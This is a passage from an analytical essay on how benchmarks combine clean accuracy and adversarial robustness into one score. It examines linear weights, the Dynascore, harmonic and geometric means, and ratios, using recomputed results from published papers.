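It also shows which rankings are fragile. B-MTARD leads RSLAD by 0.12 points in the MobileNet-v2 results, and the break-even weight between them is 0.51. Anyone who puts slightly more than half the weight on robustness should therefore prefer RSLAD. With the larger ResNet-18 the break-even weight is 0.54. (SCORE, another method in that comparison, is on the Pareto frontier, but no value of w puts it first.)

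Whether a break-even weight exists also depends on the threat model. Zhao and colleagues ran Square Attack on its own, with a limit of 100 queries. Against this weaker adversary, B-MTARD's MobileNet-v2 has higher clean accuracy than RSLAD's and higher accuracy under attack (79.61% to 73.07%), so it scores higher at any w.

In Gürel and colleagues' results, one ranking depends on whether accuracy under attack gets a weight of 0.4 or 0.5. They tested sign classifiers against physical attacks on stop signs, which alter the sign itself. Adversarial training with a budget of 8 gave 97.5% clean accuracy and 37.5% under attack, while a budget of 16 gave 87.5% and 50%. The two tie at a weight of 0.44. Every composite in the table is a plain average, which puts the budget of 16 ahead by 68.75 to 67.5. But they trained their own system for this test on the prior belief that the balance between ordinary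 and adversarial inputs was 0.4. If 0.4 was the adversarial share, using it as the weight would put the budget of 8 ahead by 73.5 to 72.5.

The table below applies the same calculation to the published results in the previous section, comparing robust models with ordinary ones. The three leaderboard rows are based on the assumption that an attack reduces the ordinary model's accuracy to zero, as happened to Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

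| Comparison | ΔC | ΔR | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (Raghunathan and colleagues) | 7.9 | 45.0 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, the same with 500,000 extra pictures for both models | 4.6 | 58.2 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust model against best ordinary model (Bunzel) | 5.9 | 75.3 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet, likewise | 12.2 | 62.1 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100, likewise | 21.0 | 44.8 | 0.32 |
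| Tiny-ImageNet, adversarial training (Zhao and colleagues) | 13.1 | 17.4 | 0.43 |

Better training has roughly halved the break-even weight on CIFAR-10, so a robust model is now the better choice at a lower rate of attack. The figures for Raghunathan and colleagues are probably slightly too low, because their weaker PGD attack inflates ΔR. On the harder datasets, the robust model is better only if adversaries attack a large share of inputs, at least when all errors are equally harmful.

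### When errors cost different amounts

Suppose an error on an attacked input costs k times as much as an error on an ordinary one, and adversaries attack a share p of inputs. The expected cost per input is

(1 − p)(1 − C) + pk(1 − R)

Setting the costs of the two models equal moves the break-even share of attacked inputs to

p* = ΔC / (ΔC + kΔR)

For Zhao and colleagues' ordinary and adversarially trained networks:

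| Cost of an error under attack, relative to an ordinary error | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|
| one tenth | 69% |
| the same | 18% |
| 10 times | 2.1% |
| 100 times | 0.2% |

The right k depends on the application. A car that misreads a stop sign is in the same danger whether the cause is a sticker or bad light, so k is about 1. In fraud detection, an attacker who finds an alteration that works can reuse it and will choose the most profitable transactions, so k may be large.

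Let p be the fraction of inputs attacked and k be how many times worse an error under attack is than an ordinary error. A linear composite can account for both if the weight on worst-case accuracy is w = kp / (1 − p + kp). With 5% of inputs attacked and k = 10, w is 0.34. Equal weights imply that k = (1 − p)/p. Someone who expects adversaries to attack 1% of inputs and still uses w = 0.5 is treating an error under attack as 99 times worse than an ordinary error. That may be reasonable for some systems, but researchers who use equal weights rarely argue for it.

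Another weakness of the formula is that it applies the same p to both models. Adversaries may well attack a model more often if attacks on it succeed. Suppose that 20% of inputs to the undefended network are attacks, compared with 5% for the adversarially trained one, and that all errors are equally harmful. The undefended network is then right 74.7% of the time and the adversarially trained one 81.8%. If the attack rate were 5% for both, the undefended network would be ahead, 88.7% to 81.8%. A fixed w therefore understates the value of robustness when robustness deters attackers.

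### Weights as preferences

Attack rates and costs are often unknown, but weights can also come from what users want. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) applies the economic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a good, to leaderboards for language-processing models. The consumers here are people who choose models, and their utility may depend on accuracy, speed, size, fairness and robustness. A typical leaderboard ranks by accuracy alone, so a developer who makes a model more robust to attack gains nothing in rank, although people who deploy models value robustness.

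Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that no single ranking can satisfy everyone, because users' preferences differ. They recommend that leaderboards publish all the relevant measurements and let each user set the weights and filter out unsuitable models.

They suggest two ways to estimate weights for a group of users with similar needs. The direct way is to ask the users what they would pay to improve one property with the others held constant. In a linear composite, if a user would pay $700 for an extra point of C and $300 for an extra point of R, the weight on R is w = 0.3.

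The indirect way is to record which models people use and find the utility function that best explains their choices. A company that knowingly picks Zhao and colleagues' ordinary network over the adversarially trained one behaves as if w were below 0.18. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that usage figures are rarely public and that people may choose without complete information. Incomplete information seems a serious problem for robustness, because a buyer who never saw R reveals nothing about how much he values it.

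### The Dynascore

In *Dynaboard*, Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) tried to get default weights from the models themselves. Dynaboard is an online platform that runs language-processing models on the same data and virtual hardware. It measures their performance, speed (throughput), memory use, fairness and robustness, and combines the five into one score, the Dynascore.

The method starts from indifference curves, each of which joins all the combinations of two goods that a user likes equally. The slope of a curve gives the marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one good the user would give up for one more unit of the other. For the linear composite, the curves are straight lines, so a user would always give up (1 − w)/w points of R for one more point of C.

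Ma and colleagues can't observe users' curves, so they estimate the rate from the differences between existing models. They assume that all models lie on one curve, so that users like them equally, and take four steps:

1. Turn every metric into something users want more of. Memory use, for example, becomes memory saved out of 16 GB.
2. Sort the models by performance.
3. For each neighbouring pair, divide the difference in the metric M by the difference in performance, ignoring signs.
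4. Average the results. This is the average marginal rate of substitution, or AMRS.

The AMRS serves as an exchange rate. If it is 0.5 GB per point of accuracy, one gigabyte saved is worth two points. The score of a model x is then

Dynascore(x) = sum over all metrics M of w_M × M(x) / AMRS(M)

where performance has an exchange rate of 1. By default performance has a weight of one half, and the other four metrics have one eighth each. Ma and colleagues rejected five equal weights because these would favour degenerate models, which are fast and small but useless.

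They ignore signs because one model is often better than its neighbour on both metrics, which leaves no trade-off to measure. They then assume that the extra performance would have lowered the other metric by the same amount. For robustness in their sentiment task, this assumption covers three of the six neighbouring pairs. The exchange rate is therefore partly a convention, and it reflects the models developers have built rather than the trade-offs users would accept.

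### A classifier that ignores its input

The sentiment task is to classify a text as positive, negative or neutral. Ma and colleagues measure performance with F1, which combines the share of a model's answers for a label that are correct with the share of that label's true cases that the model finds. They include a majority baseline, which ignores the text and always gives the most common label in the training data. FastText is a small, fast classifier, and BERT and DeBERTa are larger neural networks.

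| Model | F1 | Fairness | Robustness | Dynascore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.07 | 94.08 | 79.21 | 71.31 |
| BERT | 68.71 | 93.49 | 72.75 | 66.81 |
| Majority baseline | 35.93 | 100 | 100 | 57.94 |
| FastText | 53.32 | 78.52 | 65.82 | 57.39 |

The baseline beats FastText although its F1 is 17 points lower, partly because of how Dynaboard measures robustness. Ma and colleagues introduce spelling mistakes and small paraphrases and check whether the model's answer changes. They measure fairness the same way, replacing "he" with "they", for example, or "James" with "Jamal". A classifier that ignores its input never changes its answer, so it gets 100 on both. Robust accuracy R would avoid this because it counts only correct answers. A constant classifier has R equal to C, so its linear composite is also C, whatever the weight.

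Ma and colleagues do not report the exchange rates, but recalculating them from the published table gives scores within a point of theirs and almost the same difference between the two classifiers.

| Metric | Baseline's lead over FastText | Units per point of F1 | Lead in F1 points | Weight | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | −17.39 | 1 | −17.39 | 1/2 | −8.70 |
| Fairness | 21.48 | 0.54 | 40.1 | 1/8 | +5.02 |
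| Robustness | 34.18 | 1.09 | 31.5 | 1/8 | +3.93 |
| Throughput (texts per second) | 2.60 | 1.27 | 2.0 | 1/8 | +0.25 |
| Memory saved (GB) | 0.62 | 2.42 | 0.3 | 1/8 | +0.03 |

Fairness has a nominal weight of one eighth, but each point of it converts into almost two points of F1. It contributes more to the baseline's score than F1 does, about 23 points compared with 18. The conversion rate is so high because the five large networks hardly differ in fairness, with scores between 93.3 and 94.1. Under this method, a small spread counts as evidence that developers won't sacrifice fairness for performance, but it could equally mean that fairness doesn't vary much among models of this type. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a metric would become infinitely valuable if every model had the same value on it.

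The result is also close enough that raising the weight on F1 from 50% to 52% would put FastText ahead. Instead of adjusting weights, a leaderboard can exclude useless models before ranking. *PhysicsBench* (2026), a leaderboard for engineering models, does this with a "viability gate".

### Exchange rates for clean and robust accuracy

The same recipe works on any table of C and R, although Dynaboard itself does not measure worst-case accuracy. Applying it to the ten ResNet-18 networks that Zhao and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, with C as the performance metric, gives an AMRS of about 14. A point of AutoAttack accuracy would then count a fourteenth as much as a point of clean accuracy. With half the weight on each metric, the result is equivalent to a linear composite with w = 0.07, and the undefended network ranks first.

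Most of that figure comes from pairs with nearly identical clean accuracy. Two of the networks differ by 0.09 points in C, or nine test images, and by 4.71 points in R, which gives a ratio of 52. Ma and colleagues skip a pair only if its performance differs by less than 0.0001. They accept that changing this threshold can change the ranking, and that one could argue for a higher one, since many language datasets are too small for even a difference of 0.1 to be statistically significant. For C and R, at least, an explicit estimate of attack rates and costs seems a better basis for w than this average.

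### Choosing and reporting weights

Ma and colleagues present their exchange rates as a starting point. Users can change the weights, and the site then re-ranks the models. In the sentiment task, shifting weight towards speed and memory moved FastText from last place to third.

*Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2022) used the Dynascore to compare search systems on accuracy, cost and delay, and plotted the winner for many sets of weights. On one dataset, versions of ColBERTv2 generally won when accuracy had the most weight, while a cheaper system generally won when cost and delay had much more weight. BM25, an old keyword method, won only when accuracy had almost no weight.

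They also describe setting a minimum for one property and ranking by another, as an alternative to weighting. Among Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-18 networks, requiring at least 85% clean accuracy and then ranking by AutoAttack accuracy selects B-MTARD, while requiring at least 50% AutoAttack accuracy and then ranking by clean accuracy selects RSLAD. A minimum may be easier to justify than a weight, but it leaves the models below it unranked.

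Sometimes the weights make little difference to a ranking. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests language models on long financial tasks, ranks 13 models by the average of nine metrics. Dropping any one metric reversed the order of at most one of the 78 pairs of models.

Readers need the formula to check how much the weights matter. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), a study of a contest for industrial AI agents, warns that rankings based on several weighted components can depend on implementation choices that entrants cannot see.

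The Dynascore needs even more context than a fixed average, because its exchange rates change whenever someone adds a model. They also differ between tasks, so a model that scores 50 on sentiment and 45 on another task is not necessarily better at sentiment. Ma and colleagues therefore ask anyone who quotes a Dynascore to give the model's rank, the scores of the other models on the same leaderboard and the weights.

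## Harmonic means, geometric means and ratios

A linear composite lets high clean or worst-case accuracy make up for a zero in the other, as it did for Zhao and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network. Some researchers want to know whether a model works acceptably both with and without an adversary, so they want a score that stays low when worst-case accuracy is low, even if clean accuracy is high.

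Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, ran into this while comparing network designs. Some of their networks were designed by hand and others came from neural architecture search, in which a program looks for a good design. None had adversarial training. They proposed the Harmonic Robustness Score (HRS), with accuracy under attack standing in for R:

HRS = 2CR / (C + R)

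This is the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of 1/C and 1/R. A small accuracy has a large reciprocal, so the smaller of the two dominates the result. The table lists four of their CIFAR-10 networks, the first two hand-designed, under a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Plain average | HRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-169 | 94.74% | 26.21% | 60.5 | 41.06 |
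| ResNet-18 | 93.48% | 24.27% | 58.9 | 38.53 |
| DARTS | 97.03% | 7.09% | 52.1 | 13.21 |
| ProxylessNAS | 97.92% | 3.22% | 50.6 | 6.23 |

Both scores give the same order, but the gap between first and last is only ten points with the plain average and 35 with HRS. When worst-case accuracy (R) is small, HRS is close to 2R and clean accuracy (C) hardly matters. For example, perfect clean accuracy would raise the HRS for DARTS only from 13.21 to 13.24.

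The same property makes HRS very sensitive to a weak attack. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 withstood PGD on 24% of pictures, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.8% that Raghunathan and colleagues measured for ordinary training at the same budget. If the correct figure here were also 0.8%, the network's HRS would fall from 38.5 to 1.6, while its plain average would fall only from 58.9 to 47.1.

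On CIFAR-100, the plain average and HRS rank two networks differently. NSGA-Net, a searched network, has 85.44% clean accuracy and 2.26% accuracy under PGD, while ResNet-18 has 63.87% and 6.05%. NSGA-Net has the higher plain average, 43.9 to 35.0, but ResNet-18 has the higher HRS, 11.1 to 4.4, even though it is 21.6 points less accurate on clean images and only 3.8 points more accurate on attacked ones. In a linear composite, ResNet-18 would come first only with a robustness weight above 0.85. Neither network is much use against an adversary, and I doubt that many people choosing between them would want ResNet-18.

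For users who care more about one side, Devaguptapu and colleagues add a weighted version:

HRS_β = (1 + β²)CR / (β²C + R)

They describe β as the importance of adversarial accuracy (R) over clean accuracy (C). Rearranging the formula shows that 1/R gets a weight of β²/(1 + β²) and 1/C gets the rest, so the weight on 1/R is 80% when β = 2 and 20% when β = 0.5. DARTS scores 8.7 with β = 2 and 27.4 with β = 0.5. They had no particular preference and used β = 1.

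### The same formula under other names

Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, introduce the Natural-Robustness Ratio (NRR), defined as 2CR/(C + R). Despite its name, NRR is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, not their ratio, and is identical to HRS with β = 1.

*EntProp* (Enomoto, 2024) defines an H-score with the same formula, but replaces R with the average accuracy over images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. Enomoto notes that the score is high only when both accuracies are high, which is also true of the NRR. But no adversary picks the worst corruption for each image, so an H-score and an NRR for the same network are not comparable.

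The choice of attack also affects the score. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* sensibly reports a separate harmonic mean for each of four attacks. One of its CIFAR-10 networks scores 70.59 under FGSM (a quick single-step attack), 66.31 under PGD, 65.37 under C&W and 64.16 under AutoAttack. C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that produces an error.

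### Rankings that depend on the mean

Gowda and colleagues propose a training method called CURE. It starts from an ordinarily trained network and then runs adversarial training, but at each step it updates only the weights that matter most for ordinary and attacked pictures together. Their appendix compares it with other methods on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, giving both the sum of the two accuracies and the harmonic mean. The sum ranks models exactly as the plain average does. Recomputing the scores from the accuracies for ResNet-18 gives:

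| Method | C | AutoAttack accuracy | Sum | Harmonic mean | R/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 86.76 | 49.69 | 136.45 | 63.19 | 0.573 |
| ST-AT | 83.10 | 50.50 | 133.60 | 62.82 | 0.608 |
| LAS-AT | 82.39 | 49.94 | 132.33 | 62.19 | 0.606 |
| FAT | 87.72 | 43.14 | 130.86 | 57.84 | 0.492 |
| IAD | 80.63 | 50.17 | 130.80 | 61.85 | 0.622 |
| TRADES | 82.41 | 48.37 | 130.78 | 60.96 | 0.587 |
| MART | 80.70 | 47.49 | 128.19 | 59.79 | 0.588 |
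| Adversarial training | 82.78 | 44.63 | 127.41 | 57.99 | 0.539 |

FAT, which trains on milder attacks, ranks fourth by sum and last by harmonic mean. Its sum is nearly equal to that of TRADES (130.86 versus 130.78) because it is 5.31 points more accurate on clean images and 5.23 points less accurate under attack. Its harmonic mean is three points lower than that of TRADES.

A little algebra shows where those three points come from. If M is the plain average of C and R, and G is the robustness gap, then

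harmonic mean = M − G² / 4M

The harmonic mean is the plain average minus a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between clean and worst-case accuracy. FAT and TRADES both have an average of about 65.4. The penalty is 7.6 points for FAT, which has a gap of 44.58 points, and 4.4 points for TRADES, which has a gap of 34.04.

If C&W replaces AutoAttack, FAT moves ahead of TRADES, with a harmonic mean of 63.4 against 62.6. Their accuracies under C&W are 49.66% and 50.43%. Accuracy under AutoAttack is 6.5 points lower than under C&W for FAT, but only 2.1 points lower for TRADES. The AutoAttack ranking deserves more trust here because the lowest accuracy under any attack is the closest to R, and a 20-step PGD attack already lowers FAT's accuracy to 46.69%.

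The larger WideResNet-34-10 produces a reversal at the top of the table. These are five of the eight methods, again under AutoAttack:

| Method | C | AutoAttack accuracy | Sum | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | R/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 87.05 | 52.10 | 139.15 | 67.34 | 65.19 | 0.599 |
| LAS-AT | 85.24 | 53.58 | 138.82 | 67.58 | 65.80 | 0.629 |
| ST-AT | 84.92 | 53.54 | 138.46 | 67.43 | 65.67 | 0.630 |
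| TRADES | 84.73 | 52.95 | 137.68 | 66.98 | 65.17 | 0.625 |
| IAD | 83.06 | 52.68 | 135.74 | 66.15 | 64.47 | 0.634 |

CURE ranks first by the sum of C and R, but third by both the harmonic mean and the geometric mean (the square root of C times R), which rank LAS-AT first. In a linear composite, CURE beats LAS-AT only if the robustness weight is below 0.55, and the plain average, with a weight of 0.5, is just below that threshold. Gowda and colleagues calculate NRR from C&W in their main table, where CURE leads LAS-AT by 67.6 to 67.2. Their statement that CURE has the highest NRR of all methods is correct for C&W but not for AutoAttack on this network.

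I wouldn't put much weight on the order of the top three. Their harmonic means differ by 0.6, and the figures for the competing methods come from other papers. Results for the same method and network can vary between papers by more than that.

Recomputing the published scores also reveals two errors. CURE's ResNet-18 score under C&W should be 65.40, but the table gives 65.04, apparently because two digits were swapped. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, MART's accuracies of 88.10% and 48.95% give 62.93 instead of the printed 61.25, which moves MART from just below plain adversarial training to just above it. Neither error changes which method ranks first, but readers could not have found them from the composite scores alone.

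### The geometric mean and the choice of units

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, combine accuracy with a proof-based measure of robustness. For each picture they calculate the largest change, up to a fixed limit, under which the network is provably still right. They average these radii over the test set, counting misclassified pictures as zero, and divide by the limit. This is a normalised average certified radius (ACR). Their Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff score is

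ART = √(C × ACR)

Like the harmonic mean, the geometric mean is low when either score is near zero. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8.8/255, an ordinary network has 91.84% clean accuracy and an ACR of 0.0002%. Its plain average is 45.9, which would put it ahead of two of the networks trained to be provably robust. Its ART, which is the geometric mean of the same two scores, is 0.14, against 41.8 for the weakest of those networks.

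Nurlanov and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because accuracy is a share of images and a radius is a length, so any choice of how much one counts against the other is arbitrary. Multiplying every radius by a constant c multiplies every ART score by √c, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

The plain average doesn't have this property, as two networks from their results show. One was trained with FastIBP, an existing method tuned here for the best ART, and the other with ACERT, their own method.

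| | FastIBP | ACERT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 62.84 | 62.21 |
| Average radius, % of the limit | 40.70 | 41.80 |
| Average radius, steps out of 255 | 3.58 | 3.68 |
| Plain average, using % of the limit | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Plain average, using steps | 33.2 | 32.9 |
| Geometric mean, using % of the limit | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| Geometric mean, using steps | 15.0 | 15.1 |

The winner by plain average changes with the units, although the networks are the same. The geometric mean is higher for ACERT in both units. The ranking by harmonic mean can also change with the units. The harmonic mean is higher for ACERT in both of these units, but it would be higher for FastIBP in units that made the radii more than about four times larger than the percentages.

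The argument holds for a pure change of units, but changing the limit does more than change the units. The limit caps each radius, so lowering it shortens the largest radii and leaves the small ones unchanged. Suppose one network is provably right on half its pictures up to a change of 8 steps and on none of the others, and a second is provably right on all of them up to 3 steps. With a limit of 8, their ACRs are 50% and 37.5%. With a limit of 4, they are 50% and 75%. The order of the ACRs reverses, so the order of the ART scores can too.

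The argument is also no reason to use a geometric mean for C and R, because both are shares of the same test set and have no units to convert. The choice of mean has to depend on how much one wants to penalise a gap between C and R.

### The weight inside a mean

Neither the harmonic nor the geometric mean in its basic form has a visible weight, which can make them look neutral. But each of them implies a rate of exchange between C and R, and one can calculate it by asking how many points of C a model could lose, in return for one more point of R, without changing its score. For a small change the answer is the score's derivative with respect to R divided by its derivative with respect to C:

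- plain average: 1
- geometric mean: C / R
- harmonic mean: (C / R)²

For a model with clean accuracy C = 90% and worst-case accuracy R = 50%, a point of R is worth one point of C under the plain average, 90/50 = 1.8 points under the geometric mean, and 1.8² = 3.24 points under the harmonic mean.

In a linear composite a point of R is worth w/(1 − w) points of C, so each rate corresponds to a robustness weight. At (90, 50) the geometric mean behaves like a linear composite with w = 0.64, and the harmonic mean like one with w = 0.76. Elsewhere the weights are different:

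| C | R | Weight implied by the geometric mean | Weight implied by the harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 80 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 90 | 50 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The choice of mean therefore sets a weight on robustness that varies from model to model. Because R cannot exceed C, this weight is never below one half. Replacing a plain average with a harmonic mean counts robustness more heavily for every model with a gap between C and R, and people who do this usually don't say by how much. For the β-weighted version, the exchange rate is (βC/R)², so at (90, 50) a user would have to set β to 0.56 to give a point of each equal value.

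The same is true of larger changes. If the model at (90, 50) drops to 80% clean accuracy, R must rise to 60% to keep its plain average, 56.3% to keep its geometric mean and 53.7% to keep its harmonic mean. For a model at (90, 10), R must rise to 20% to offset the same drop under the plain average, but only to 10.14% under the harmonic mean. Under the harmonic mean, then, 14 more correct answers in 10,000 attacked pictures make up for 1,000 fewer in 10,000 ordinary ones.

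Whether the weight on R should rise as R falls depends on what the adversary wants. One could argue that it should, because robustness has diminishing returns and a model that fails on almost every attacked input needs to improve its robustness more than anything else. But suppose an attacker needs only one success and can try three separate inputs, succeeding or failing on each independently. A model with R = 10% survives all three tries 0.1% of the time, and one with R = 20% survives 0.8% of the time. Raising R from 80% to 90% increases the survival rate from 51% to 73%. Against this attacker, a point of robustness adds more protection when R is high, which is the opposite of how the harmonic mean weights it.

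A harmonic mean is also harder to interpret than a linear composite, because the closest it comes to a forecast of accuracy is in a rather contrived case. Someone would have to run the model on ordinary inputs until it got 100 right, then on attacked inputs until it got another 100 right, and few users need a fixed number of correct answers to attacked inputs. At (90, 50), this would take about 111 ordinary inputs and 200 attacked ones, so the model would be right on 200 out of 311, or 64.3%, which is the harmonic mean.

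### Ratios

Let q stand for the ratio R/C, the share of initially correct answers that survive the attack. All three means are equal to C multiplied by some function of q:

- plain average: C × (1 + q)/2
- geometric mean: C × √q
- harmonic mean: C × 2q/(1 + q)

A composite made up of q alone omits the factor C, so it doesn't show whether the model is accurate in the first place.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, use this ratio for both common corruptions and attacks, but they warn that an untrained model that answers at random would look completely robust. Its ratio is 1 because it is as accurate on corrupted pictures as on clean ones. On their test set of 100 classes, its accuracy would be about 1% on both, so all three means would also be about 1%. When the ratio uses worst-case accuracy,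 a classifier that always gives the same answer also has a ratio of 1.

As a precaution, they compare ratios only between networks with similar clean accuracy, though how similar is a matter of judgement. In one comparison, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 73.3%, and a version with a form of adversarial training has 69.4%. Both have a ratio of 0.78 on pictures with altered brightness. Multiplying the ratio by each clean accuracy gives accuracies of 57.2% and 54.1% on those pictures, so two networks with equal "robustness scores" differ there by about three percentage points.

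The results of Gowda and colleagues show a clearer failure of the ratio. It ranks IAD first on both networks, although IAD has the lowest clean accuracy of the eight methods. ST-AT beats IAD on both measures in both tables, and on WideResNet-34-10 so do LAS-AT and TRADES. None of the three means could rank IAD above a method that beats it on both measures. At (90, 50), a model that gains a point of clean accuracy must also gain 0.56 points of R to keep the same ratio, so no robustness weight between 0 and 1 can reproduce how the ratio treats the two measures.

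Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CHAOS*, tried to repair the ratio. Their benchmark tests whether models that read both images and text can answer questions about charts after blurring, fading, typing errors and similar disturbances. They wanted a score that takes clean accuracy into account, so that a weak model and a strong one with the same drop would not look equally robust. With accuracies as fractions, their score at one level of disturbance is

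1 − (1 − R) / ((R/C)² + 1/C)

where R is accuracy on the disturbed charts, and the final score averages this over the levels. For the examples they give, it behaves as intended. A model that falls from 80% to 70% scores 0.85, and one that falls from 60% to 50% scores 0.79.

The score is misleading at low accuracies. A model that falls from 10% to 8% scores 0.91, higher than one that falls from 80% to 70%, because the 1/C in the denominator becomes very large when C is small and shrinks the whole penalty. Moured and colleagues state that the score is 0 when a model fails on every disturbed chart, but setting R to 0 in their formula gives 1 − C, so a model with 10% clean accuracy that then fails completely would score 0.90. They also state that a model with no drop scores 1, but one that stays at 80% scores 0.91. The general-purpose and document-reading models they tested have clean accuracies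 between 59% and 88%, so the worst distortions lie outside the range they needed. Even within that range, the score falls if C rises and R stays the same. For example, raising C from 80% to 90% with R at 70% lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.83.

Another kind of ratio compares a model with a baseline. Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues (2024), in *PushPull-Net*, changed the first layer of a network to make it less sensitive to noise and blur, and wanted to know whether the gain on corrupted pictures was worth the loss on clean ones. Let E be the clean error and K the average error on corrupted pictures, with E₀ and K₀ for the unmodified network. Their net reduction in error is

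½ × [ (E₀ − E)/E₀ + β(K₀ − K)/K₀ ]

and a positive value favours the modified network. They try two values of β. The first is 1, which they describe as giving robustness and accuracy equal weight. The second is K₀/E₀, which allows for corrupted pictures being harder, and which is 2.81 for their ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes. With β = 2.81 almost all their variants beat the baseline. With β = 1 they single out one that still does, a variant whose clean error is 20.8% instead of 20.7% and whose corruption error is 55.9% instead of about 58.2%.

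Those descriptions are misleading if accuracy is measured in percentage points. With β = K₀/E₀, the formula simplifies to the total reduction in the two errors divided by 2E₀. This setting weights the two accuracies equally, so the score is positive exactly when their plain average improves. With β = 1, the formula divides each improvement by its own baseline error. The baseline makes 2.81 times as many errors on corrupted pictures as on clean ones, so a point of clean accuracy counts 2.81 times as much as a point of corruption accuracy, and the robustness weight is 1/3.81, or 0.26.

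## What a single number leaves out, and the case for having one

Bunzel keeps the two accuracies in separate columns because, in his words, "any scalarization hides information". A scalarization is a rule that turns several measurements into one number, so the objection applies to weighted averages, means and ratios alike. Two numbers go in and one comes out, so something is bound to get lost. Whether the loss matters depends on what people do with the score. If they use it to choose a model, the argument against it has three premises and a conclusion:

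1. Different pairs of clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R can have the same score.
2. Users differ in how they value those pairs.
3. Nobody can work out the pair from the score.
4. So the score alone cannot tell a user which model to choose.

Every composite in common use can give the same score to models with different clean accuracy (C) and worst-case accuracy (R). With equal weights, a model with C = 90% and R = 40% scores 65, and so does one with C = 70% and R = 60%. FAT and TRADES nearly tie in the same way in Gowda and colleagues' results. A composite hides much less about a very good model than about a mediocre one. R cannot exceed C, and C cannot exceed 100%, so with equal weights a score S puts R between 2S − 100 and S. A score of 65 allows any R from 30% to 65%, while a score of 95 allows only 90% to 95%.

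Users weight clean and worst-case accuracy differently because their attack rates and error costs differ. This affects which of two models they should choose only if their weights fall on opposite sides of a break-even weight. For Zhao and colleagues' ordinary and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, that weight is 0.18, so users with w = 0.3 and w = 0.9 should both choose the adversarially trained network. Disagreement between users doesn't arise when there is only one, such as a company that knows its attack rate and costs. A linear composite with the company's own w ranks models by how much their errors would cost it, so the company can choose a model using that score alone.

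The third premise fails as soon as a paper prints one accuracy beside the score. If w is known,

R = (S − (1 − w)C) / w

For example, B-MTARD's score of 66.84 and clean accuracy of 89.09% give R = 2 × 66.84 − 89.09 = 44.59%, which matches the published 44.58% apart from rounding.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion fails when one model dominates the rest, because every user should then prefer that model. The argument therefore works against a score published on its own, when the choice is between models on the Pareto frontier and users' weights fall on both sides of the break-even point. It doesn't apply to a score printed next to C and R, as Zhao and colleagues and Gowda and colleagues present theirs.

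### A frontier model that no weight selects

Linear composites have another problem, which remains even if every user can set w freely. Take three models, none of which dominates another:

| Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Score at w = 0.25 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 77.5 | 65 | 52.5 |
| 80% | 48% | 72 | 64 | 56 |
| 70% | 60% | 67.5 | 65 | 62.5 |

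The model at (80, 48) scores higher than the one at (90, 40) only if w is above 0.56, and higher than the one at (70, 60) only if w is below 0.45. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the model at (80, 48) never comes first.

But suppose a user needs at least 75% clean accuracy and, given that, wants as much robustness as possible. This rules out (70, 60), and (80, 48) is eight points more robust than (90, 40), so the middle model is the right choice. A linear composite can't represent this preference because it trades clean accuracy for robustness at the same rate everywhere, whereas this user would give up a lot of clean accuracy above 75% and none below it.

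On a plot, the middle model, (80, 48), lies just below the straight line from (90, 40) to (70, 60), which passes through (80, 50). Pairs with equal linear scores also form straight lines, so the highest-scoring line that still touches a model always touches one of the outer two. A score whose lines are curved can rank the middle model first. With β = 0.6, Devaguptapu and colleagues' weighted harmonic mean gives 67.6 for (90, 40), 68.0 for (80, 48) and 67.0 for (70, 60). The problem is therefore with linear scores, not single numbers in general, although this harmonic mean ranks the middle model first only when β is between about 0.58 and 0.65.

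The linear ranking can also be defended, because the user could deploy both outer models and pick one at random for each input. Average clean accuracy would then be 80%, which meets the 75% limit, and robust accuracy would be at least 50%, which beats the middle model. This works only if the adversary gets one try per input. An adversary who can keep resubmitting the same picture will eventually face whichever model fails on it, and robust accuracy then drops to at most 40%.

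The problem also occurs with real networks. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* reports five versions of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, one trained normally and four trained adversarially at different budgets. The table gives their accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and compares two ways of choosing among them.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 | Weights that put it first | Minimum clean accuracy that selects it |
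|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95.09% | 0.00% | below 0.18 | 93.10% to 95.09% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 7.12% | none | 91.12% to 93.09% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 17.95% | 0.18 to 0.23 | 88.52% to 91.11% |
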